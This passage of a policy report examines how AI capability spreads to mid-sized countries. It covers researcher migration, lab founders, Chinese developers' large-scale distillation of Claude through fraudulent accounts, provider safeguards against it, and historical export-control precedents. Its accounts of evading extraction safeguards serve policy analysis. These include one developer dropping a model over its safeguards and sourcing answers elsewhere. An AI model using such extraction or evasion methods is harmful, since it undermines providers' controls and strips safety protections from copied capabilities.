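The two sources give very different counts for mid-sized countries. India has more than eight times as many people as South Korea in Zeki's data, but at NeurIPS South Korea has more than eight times as many as India. Zeki probably counts many people who apply AI, while NeurIPS selects for those who advance it. No one would have predicted from France's count in either source that Mistral would come from there.

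The index's most quoted finding on talent is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, including 80 per cent in the last year. This wording is misleading because the chart beside the claim on Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) web page shows net flows, and the full chapter also measures mobility that way. A net figure can fall much faster than arrivals. If 400 people arrive and 164 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals then fall by 63 per cent to 150 and departures fall to 124, the net gain falls by 89 per cent to 26.

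America's net inflow of AI researchers has still fallen sharply, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, though it has not yet turned negative. This is partly because researchers are moving less in general. Stanford HAI finds that arrivals and departures are both falling. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026), which uses a much broader definition of AI talent, reports only a 12 per cent fall in movement over a year and finds that the United States is extending its lead in attracting skilled workers generally.

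### What founders take with them

A handful of people can start a competitive laboratory, so national totals can obscure the moves that matter most. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in April 2023. Mensch had co-written DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper, which found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Five months after its founding, Mistral released Mistral 7B, which beat a Meta model almost twice its size on standard benchmarks.

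Mistral's delay d was therefore close to zero for the methods of 2023, but it lacked computing power. It rented chips from CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and used Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy. Three years later, compute is still its main handicap, and its founders' inside knowledge of American laboratories is less current. All three founders had worked in Paris, so American visa rules did not affect their departure.

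Sakana AI's founders had less experience with large training runs and more with original research. David Ha and Llion Jones had both worked at Google, where Jones co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others. They started the company in Tokyo in 2023 with Ren Ito, a former diplomat. They had no large cluster, so they looked for methods that didn't need one. In 2024 they used an evolutionary search to combine existing open models into new ones without a costly training run. Sakana's Fugu product also builds on other companies' models.

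A country can keep most of its foreign researchers and still train the founder of a serious competitor. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot. Another also founded a company, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities.

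China needs such returners less than it used to. DeepSeek's seven main papers list 356 authors, and the Hoover Institution found affiliations for 271 of them. Of those, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

Most people who leave a frontier laboratory don't go to a mid-sized developer. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Zeki data in Fortune (2026). DeepMind is based in London, so some of Britain's best-trained people are probably moving to American employers without leaving the country.

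### Visas, recruitment and deemed exports

American policy has made the United States less welcoming to Chinese researchers, but this seems to affect people deciding whether to come more than those already there. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays since 2018, talk of banning Chinese students, and indictments of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. Yet most of the 100 researchers in their study stayed. They were already established when the pressure grew, so their choices are a poor guide to what students in China will do now. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

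In September 2025 President Trump also set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for a year. The immigration service later explained that the fee applies to people hired from abroad, not to foreign students already in the country who switch to the visa. It therefore most affects companies that want to hire an experienced engineer from a city such as Paris or Seoul. The fee came too late in the year to explain much of the fall in the index's 2025 figures.

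Mid-sized states have tried to recruit the people America deters. BCG counts nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers moving to the UAE, and finds that France and Spain gained in every category of talent. Few of these people train AI models. In Zeki's data, the net gains of all countries except the United States add up to about 16 people, while America's own net gain has shrunk by almost 300 since 2022. Allied countries have therefore picked up very little of the talent America lost, at least among the people Zeki tracks. Many of those who would otherwise have moved to the United States probably stayed in their home countries.

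The deemed-export rule does little to slow the spread of training know-how, because it applies only to controlled technology, such as advanced chip designs. General knowledge of how to train a language model is mostly not controlled. A French engineer at a California lab can usually learn it and take it home, subject to their contract and trade-secret law.

An order that controls the models themselves, by contrast, can cover a laboratory's own foreign staff, as the ban in June did at Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and infer that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these engineers. That goes too far, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, whom the usual rules don't count as foreign. But if a laboratory had 1,000 technical staff, 700 of them foreign-born, and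 half of those 700 were citizens or permanent residents, a ban would still stop 350 people from working on its main product. The laboratory would have to divide its code, test results and meetings between staff with permission and staff without, and its American staff would lose the help of colleagues who may be the only ones who understand part of the system.

A lasting ban could also spread the knowledge it was meant to contain. Engineers who can't work on the main project have a good reason to leave, and they would take with them several years' experience of large training runs. Mistral or a national programme might gain more from hiring 20 of them than from any published paper.

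### How distillation works

Developers can also learn from a better model without hiring anyone who built it. In distillation, they train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a more capable "teacher". Leading laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose a sentence in a hospital letter begins "The patient's condition is", and the teacher gives "stable" a probability of 0.7, "unchanged" 0.2 and "critical" 0.1. In the original form of distillation, the developer adjusts the student to minimise

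L = −Σ p_T(w) log p_S(w),

where p_T(w) and p_S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word w, and the sum runs over all possible words. L is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student learns from this one example that "unchanged" is also a reasonable choice and that "critical" is less likely.

Customers of a hosted model usually see only the finished text. If the teacher wrote "stable", the developer can only minimise −log p_S("stable"), which raises the student's probability for that single word. The student needs training on many similar answers to learn which other words the teacher might have written. Text-only distillation therefore needs more examples, but it works on any model whose answers the developer can collect.

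Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behaviour. The student can pick up the teacher's way of breaking down a programming problem, using tools or checking its own work, which can improve its performance on tasks the teacher's answers didn't cover. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and its own size and earlier training limit how much it can absorb. Imitation alone won't usually take the student past the teacher, although the developer can train it further afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers had little to do with either subject.

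Distillation, like downloading a model, doesn't teach a developer how the model's makers trained it. But developers can get some of that knowledge by asking a hosted model for advice. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and that another Chinese company, SenseTime, used it to launch and monitor training runs.

### Anthropic's account of 190 million exchanges

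Anthropic first described large-scale distillation of Claude in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
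|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be 380 billion tokens, or about 4 per cent of the text on which SK Telecom trained A.X K1. That is a very large amount for post-training, but too little to replace the first, most expensive stage of training. Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges can produce significant gains.

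Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so it has better evidence of how much there was than of what each company did with the answers. Some of the traffic also wasn't straightforward distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Z.ai used Claude partly to grade and clean data. We therefore can't work out from the traffic totals how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

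The account does offer another explanation for GLM-5.3's leap in cyber skills. Before the release, Z.ai wrote hacking challenges from public data on software flaws. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because of the safeguards, then collected answers from another American company's top model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Z.ai's own description of how the model practiced on cyber tasks may also be true, since a developer can use another model's answers to prepare its own model for practice.

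OpenAI makes similar claims. It accused DeepSeek of free-riding in a February memo to a House committee, according to TechInformed. VOA reports that OpenAI has since disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In July, two months before Anthropic published its figures, it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot's account is partly compatible with Anthropic's, because a company can improve its architecture and still train on Claude's answers.

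### Whether the safeguards work

American companies have made their models harder to distil. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect large-scale extraction, and it tries to identify suspicious accounts run by the same organisation so that it can ban them together.

There is some evidence that this has slowed Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, relies on people familiar with the companies. According to them, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards. Moonshot also slowed down, and has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

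These accounts are anonymous, and none gives the length of the delay caused by safeguards alone. November's new American chip rule may delay the same models further. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation should affect smaller, intermediate releases first, because those depend mostly on post-training. But Z.ai released a model of this kind, GLM-5.4, in late November while its flagship was late. Moonshot's switch to other teacher models suggests that one company's safeguards achieve little unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

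### Developers who use outputs lawfully

An allied developer can lawfully distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it, as GLM-5.2's does, or another model with its provider's permission. It generally can't train a rival to Claude or ChatGPT on their answers, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models that way. These terms apply equally to French and Chinese laboratories. A national programme that planned to fill gaps in its Hindi or Korean training data with Claude's answers would first need an agreement with Anthropic.

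Safeguards can also flag honest customers. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to Anthropic, so a genuine start-up in either country may look more suspicious than one in Ohio. Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when honest customers greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 10,000 fraudulent ones. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones would flag 9,500 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic doesn't publish its error rate, but it can ask users it suspects to verify their identity before it bans them, which should clear many of the honest ones.

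Some allied developers may be using distilled answers without knowing it. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a Singaporean or German firm that buys a similar dataset may not be able to tell where it came from. Firms that build on Qwen or Kimi may also be unable to tell whether those models were trained on distilled answers. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommend penalizing illicit extraction and working with allies on common rules. If the penalties extended to models derived from Chinese ones, they would affect allied firms that never sent Claude a request.

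Effective safeguards against distillation would also weaken the hedge that open weights give states that depend on foreign AI. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai pass on whatever they learn from American models to anyone who downloads theirs. If the safeguards delay each Chinese release by three months, a ministry in Jakarta or Lisbon that relies on those releases falls three months further behind. American companies could make up for this by licensing distillation to developers in allied countries, with limits on what they copy and where the resulting model goes. A mid-sized developer would then have better training data than it can lawfully get today, though it would need the provider's permission for each new version.

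## How AI's spread compares with that of weapons and earlier dual-use technology

Governments have tried to control encryption software, supercomputers, satellite parts, navigation signals and nuclear fuel, with very mixed results. All of these cases have some bearing on AI, but published weights, hosted models, chips and know-how spread in different ways, so a precedent that fits one can be misleading about another.

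### Scoring AI against weapons

The table compares the spread of AI with that of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon), combat aircraft, and small drones that both hobbyists and armies buy. A score of 3 means the property helps the item spread, and 1 means it holds the item back. The scores are rough judgements.

| Property | Published weights | Hosted models | AI chips | Training know-how | Fissile material | Combat aircraft | Small drones |
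|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to copy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Easy to move unnoticed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Many suppliers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Little unwritten skill needed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Little reorganisation needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong civilian demand | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Supplier can't switch it off | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
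| Total | 20 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 19 |

Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it for the price of a disk. Customers can't copy a hosted model, but they can reproduce some of what it does through distillation. Making chips, aircraft or fissile material, by contrast, takes large, specialised plants, although a hobbyist can build a small drone from parts sold online. Engineers can pass on know-how only by working alongside other people for months.

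Some weapons and dual-use technologies are easier to hide than others. Kimi K3's weights fit on a portable drive, a small drone fits in a suitcase, and border guards cannot inspect what a traveller knows. Smugglers can move chips a server at a time, but a frontier cluster is hard to hide because it needs over 100 megawatts of power. The 25 kg of uranium-235 that inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb takes up less than two litres, but inspectors keep count of it, and enrichment plants are large. Combat aircraft need runways, which satellites can photograph. Providers of hosted models log their traffic, though Chinese developers have got round this with thousands of false accounts.

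The number of suppliers varies widely across both AI and weapons technology. Anyone with a copy of published model weights can pass them on. Only a few companies offer hosted frontier models, but they are split between two rival states, so neither government can shut them all down. More laboratories employ staff with experience in training models. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. No state openly sells weapons-grade nuclear material, but the equipment for making it is easier to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Around a dozen countries build combat aircraft, and far more than a dozen companies make small drones.

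A downloaded model runs on free, well-documented software, and a hosted model needs only a password. Most people can learn to fly a small drone in days. Keeping a large chip cluster running takes experienced engineers, and turning fissile material into a bomb takes specialists, though producing the material is usually harder. Air forces spend years training pilots and maintenance crews. Know-how for training AI models scores lowest because so much of it is unwritten skill.

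The items differ least in how much reorganisation they need. A ministry that wants to use a model for more than summarising letters has to change how its staff work, whether it downloads the model or rents it. Chips need a data centre, and newly hired researchers need a laboratory that lets them use what they know. An air force that already flies jets can absorb a newer type, while small drones force armies to change their tactics. Nuclear weapons require a secret programme and a new chain of command.

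Ordinary businesses want AI models, chips and people who can train models, just as farmers and film-makers buy drones. By contrast, only armed forces need fighter jets, and weapons-grade material has few civilian uses, although low-enriched uranium fuels power stations.

The provider of a hosted AI model can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June. The seller of a chip, a fighter jet or reactor fuel can only refuse the next delivery, spare part or update. Iran, for example, kept flying American F-14s for decades after the United States cut off supplies in 1979, and the owner of a small drone can usually find parts elsewhere. No one can take back published model weights or an engineer's knowledge.

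The totals count every property equally, which is arbitrary. Still, published model weights score close to small drones, and chips score closer to fissile material than anything else in AI does. The total for hosted models is misleading, because a supplier that can cut off its customers keeps control even if every other property of the product helps it spread.

### Whether followers catch up

Political scientists disagree about what holds back states that try to adopt a military innovation after others. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and the ability to reorganise. His "adoption-capacity theory" calls the money required financial intensity, which depends on unit cost and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. It calls the ability to reorganise organisational capital, meaning an armed force's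 capacity to change its recruitment, training and operations. The theory predicts that established powers do best when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, while newcomers have a better chance when it is cheap but disruptive.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

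Organisational capital is hard to measure. In his study of the spread of suicide bombing, Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a measure of their flexibility. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected on H-Diplo/ISSF, an international relations forum, that size was a better measure.

Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He noted that training needs expensive hardware, but a trained algorithm is software that runs on much less. If computing power became cheap enough, companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. If it stayed too expensive, AI would spread only deliberately, through trade and agreements between states, or through espionage. Since then, frontier training has become too expensive for nearly every country, but companies publish weights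 that give followers much of what cheap training would have given them.

For allied developers, the theory predicts that money will limit who can train a model and organisational capacity will limit who can use one well. It also implies that a young company such as Mistral should adapt faster than an old ministry. Horowitz also expected wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, to be keen on military AI because it lets them replace scarce recruits with machines.

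Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, emphasize skill more. They argue that copying a weapon is cheaper than inventing it only if two conditions hold. The copier must have enough "absorptive capacity", meaning it can build the necessary laboratories, factories and workforce fairly easily, and it must get the inventor's knowledge before the weapon is obsolete. Both conditions often held a century ago. In 1905 Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships, but by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

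Since then, weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Having the blueprints doesn't solve problems like this. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools weren't accurate enough to produce them.

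The Soviet Union got suitable tools from companies in countries allied with the United States. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold it precision milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The sale broke the rules of COCOM, the group through which Western countries coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. This classic case of diversion shows why know-how and equipment have to be considered together, since the stolen information was of little use until the machines arrived.

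Help from an ally doesn't guarantee success either. Japan had worked with the United States on weapons for decades when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16. Gilli and Gilli cite a judgement that the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

On this view, an allied developer should find it easy to run a downloaded model and hard to train a good one. In the defence website War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on unwritten knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." That fits the experience of developers who can read every published paper and still struggle with a large training run.

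But civilian industry helps a country more in AI than in fighter production. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons production has become too specialised for civilian industry to help much. In AI, civilian companies build the frontier systems, and followers can buy the same chips and use much of the same software. Mistral's model beat a larger Meta model five months after the company was founded, while a new aircraft company could not overtake Lockheed Martin that quickly.

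Complexity is only part of the reason for China's slow progress with fighters. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls and intellectual property law, and adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. Most American allies don't need to copy a stealth fighter because they can buy the F-35. Similarly, a state that can rely on a hosted AI model has less reason to train its own.

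*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses across the whole economy and need other inventions to go with them, so their full benefits take a long time to arrive. Industry had its first practical dynamos in the 1870s, but manufacturing didn't get the full benefit until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layout. Submarines, which have fewer uses, spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913.

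Russia had more trouble adopting military electrical technology than submarines, a narrower technology. Its forces pioneered electronic warfare in 1904, but at the battle of Tannenberg in 1914 one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its radio messages. Russia had too few electrical engineers and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its own industry couldn't make when the war cut off imports. Because Russian submarines came much closer to British standards, Ding and Dafoe doubt that general backwardness explains the electrical failure. But the submarines depended on German engines, which suggests that foreign supply mattered for the narrower technology too.

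Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI will favour countries with many competent engineers over those with a few star researchers. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they accept that adoption may be getting faster. Ding has since made a similar argument about economic power. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies have an effect only when they reach their potential users. A review in Asia Policy (2025) points out that his case depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. That assumption now looks safe, but electricity's timetable doesn't suit every use of AI. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 to look for software flaws doesn't have to redesign a factory or retrain an army. Some harms from AI could therefore spread long before most of its benefits.

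Horowitz thinks that commercially driven AI could narrow the gap between leading and lagging armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning one example of a technology, such as a single dynamo, doesn't mean an army has adopted it. They disagree partly about what counts as having a technology. A country can download a model in a day, take decades to use it well and never learn to make one. But the theories also imply different priorities for an allied government with a limited budget. Horowitz's theory would favour spending on computing power where cost is the obstacle, Gilli and Gilli's would favour people who have already trained large models, and Ding's would favour ordinary engineers throughout the economy. Ding's advice is probably the least exposed to foreign controls, since no government needs an American licence to teach its own students, though the Russian case suggests that those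 engineers will still need imported parts.

### Encryption and published weights

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export software only with short keys, often of 40 bits. That allows

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion possible keys,

which a computer testing a million keys a second could work through in less than 13 days. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

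Strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it into computers overseas. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the failure of the controls on academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

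The controls on PGP failed because each copy cost almost nothing to make and could be copied again, and the same is true of published weights. But PGP ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of the best AI chips, so a government that can't stop the download may still limit how many people run the model.

Frontier models are also harder to make than encryption software. A capable programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Only a few companies can train one, and a government can find them and stop them from publishing. The encryption precedent therefore applies fully only after a model is released, or to developers beyond a government's reach. For Washington, those developers include the Chinese companies that publish the best open models.

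### Supercomputers and chips

The supercomputer controls of the same decade are a closer match for AI chips. From January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers and set limits in MTOPS, a measure of millions of theoretical operations per second. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies needed no licence. A second tier, which included South Korea, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. A third tier needed one above 7,000 for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. It contained Russia and China, but also India and Israel. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. (The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 brought back the idea of country tiers.)

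The controls didn't stop diversion. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Ordinary computers also kept catching up with the limits, which was a bigger problem. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a computer that the US government classed as a weapon. Buyers could also link cheap machines together to do the work of a supercomputer. The government merged the top two tiers in 2001, and by early 2002 it had raised the civilian limit for the third to 190,000 MTOPS. The limit had grown to 27 times its original level in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

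Controls on AI chips should be easier to sustain. Nvidia and TSMC dominate supply, and a cluster of office computers is a poor substitute because training also needs very fast memory and connections between chips. But performance limits face the same pressure as before. As today's best chips become ordinary and competitors match them, exporters ask for a higher threshold.

AI adds a pressure in the other direction. Suppose a government wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, and that ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then three years later it takes

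10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations.

The government would have to cut its threshold by a factor of more than 200 to block the same ability, just as exporters were asking for a higher one. Chip controls can still hold back the newest and largest models, but they are a poor way to keep any fixed capability from spreading for long.

### Satellite parts and "ITAR-free" designs

American satellite export controls aimed at China also changed what America's allies bought. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Congressional investigators later concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while studying launch failures. Congress put commercial satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, effective March 1999. ITAR had no *de minimis* exemption for small amounts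 of American content, so even one controlled American component gave the US government a say over where a European satellite could go.

European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold "ITAR-free" satellites that Chinese rockets could launch, and one, Chinasat 6B, went up in 2007. The American share of the world satellite market fell over the same period, though estimates of how much vary widely. European subsidies and the collapse of the telecoms boom also contributed. Congress let the president loosen the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, though the ban on China remained.

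Avoiding American parts was harder than the "ITAR-free" label suggested. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled a State Department case over controlled electronics, some of which had gone into Chinese satellites, and Thales stopped offering its ITAR-free line.

Europe could attempt this because it already had a space industry. It has no replacement for Nvidia's chips, so an "American-free" data centre would have to use weaker hardware, much of it Chinese. Models are much easier to replace. A company whose software can call several models may be able to switch from Claude to GLM in an afternoon, and Sakana AI made the same sort of offer as Thales when it advertised Fugu as free of export-control risk. The satellite precedent is therefore a stronger warning about controls on models than on chips, at least until other countries make competitive chips.

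### GPS and hosted models

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Even after it stopped doing this, it could still deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that was reason enough for others to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored GLONASS, and Europe paid for Galileo.

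European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002 over American objections. In 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the civilian signal, but Europe carried on, and Galileo offered its first services in December 2016. Europe feared being cut off from GPS, but it also wanted contracts for its space industry. Still, an alliance and a public promise may not dissuade a state that has decided it needs its own system.

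Users of a hosted model, like users of GPS, depend on a service that someone else runs. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. A model provider also has finer control than a GPS operator. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below without identifying who receives the signal, so denying it to one country also affects its neighbours. Anthropic can close a single account, read what the customer sent and, if it collects users' nationality, block one country's citizens wherever they live.

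The comparison is weakest on the cost of independence. Galileo is expensive, but its satellites will still give accurate positions next year. A national AI model starts falling behind as soon as its developer finishes it, so an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to train new models indefinitely. Customers can get some of the protection more cheaply by using several suppliers, much as a modern phone combines signals from GPS and Galileo.

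### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear policy offered other countries something in return for restraint. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote its use and guard against misuse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards will apply.

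The bargain has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees probably helped, because they gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. The bargain has also had serious failures. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

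Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for AI, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier training properly. He argues that chips suit this kind of control because they are scarce and the United States and a handful of its allies control the supply chain. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a buyer couldn't ignore the rules for long by stockpiling them. The agreement would cover only state-of-the-art AI chips, which Belfield estimates make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

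He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of more efficient algorithms and homegrown chips. He also notes that it could seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have a capability and those that are not, a complaint many states have long made about the nuclear treaty, and that it could increase tension with China.

The analogy is weaker in two further ways. The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold every year, whereas the uranium needed for a given bomb design is stable enough for inspectors to use as a standard. Nuclear engineers can also separate civilian from military material fairly well, because the low-enriched uranium in most power stations can't fuel a bomb, but an AI model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find them for a thief.

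The structure of the deal is the part of nuclear controls that applies best to AI. A country that accepts nuclear inspections knows what it has to do and has a treaty claim to civilian technology in return. France had no such assurance when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

### Whether AI is closer to a weapon

Comparing AI with these precedents mostly means treating it as commercial technology with some military uses, and there is a good case that this understates the danger. A single criminal group with a model such as GLM-5.3 can do serious damage, even if most other people use the same model harmlessly. Frontier developers also increasingly resemble weapons laboratories, with billion-dollar facilities and closely guarded methods. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers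 from the University of Pennsylvania, takes seriously the possibility that much more advanced AI could upset the nuclear balance or put destructive capabilities in many more hands.

A technology's danger doesn't make it easier to control. Strong encryption had obvious military value, but it spread anyway because people could copy it for free. If published weights are dangerous, a working control on them would be more valuable, but it would still have to stop people from copying a file. The Perry World House papers argue that traditional arms control is badly suited to such AI, and propose new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

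Treating AI as a weapon also harms a country's civilian sectors in a way that most arms controls don't. A country that can't buy fighter jets loses little outside its armed forces, while one that can't use frontier models loses tools for its hospitals, banks and software companies, including tools that find and fix the flaws attackers exploit. For this reason, Horowitz compares AI with the internal combustion engine, which powers both tanks and ambulances. Governments generally control the tanks rather than the engines.

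The weapons comparison is more convincing for particular versions of a model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and a small group of users whom Anthropic can vet. Strict conditions on who may use it and how they secure it would resemble the rules for sensitive military equipment without cutting off ordinary customers. These conditions would work only for a while, since open models trail the frontier by four to eight months. Allied defenders could use that time to repair their systems if they also had access to Mythos 5.

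## Four designs for controls that reach third countries

Between January 2025 and November 2026 the US government wrote three schemes for controlling AI exports to third countries, and China drafted a fourth. The first American scheme sorted buyers by country, the second by the size of their orders, and the third, the only one of the three in force, by who uses the chips after delivery. China's draft sorts AI models rather than buyers.

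### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some countries. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* describes a top tier of 18 exempt countries, a middle tier of about 150 that could import chips within limits, and a bottom tier, including China and Russia, that faced an almost complete embargo. The US government had sorted supercomputer buyers in much the same way in the 1990s.

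Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* lists the exempt countries, which were close allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt. They included France, Germany and Spain, while Poland, Portugal and Greece were in the middle tier with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore.

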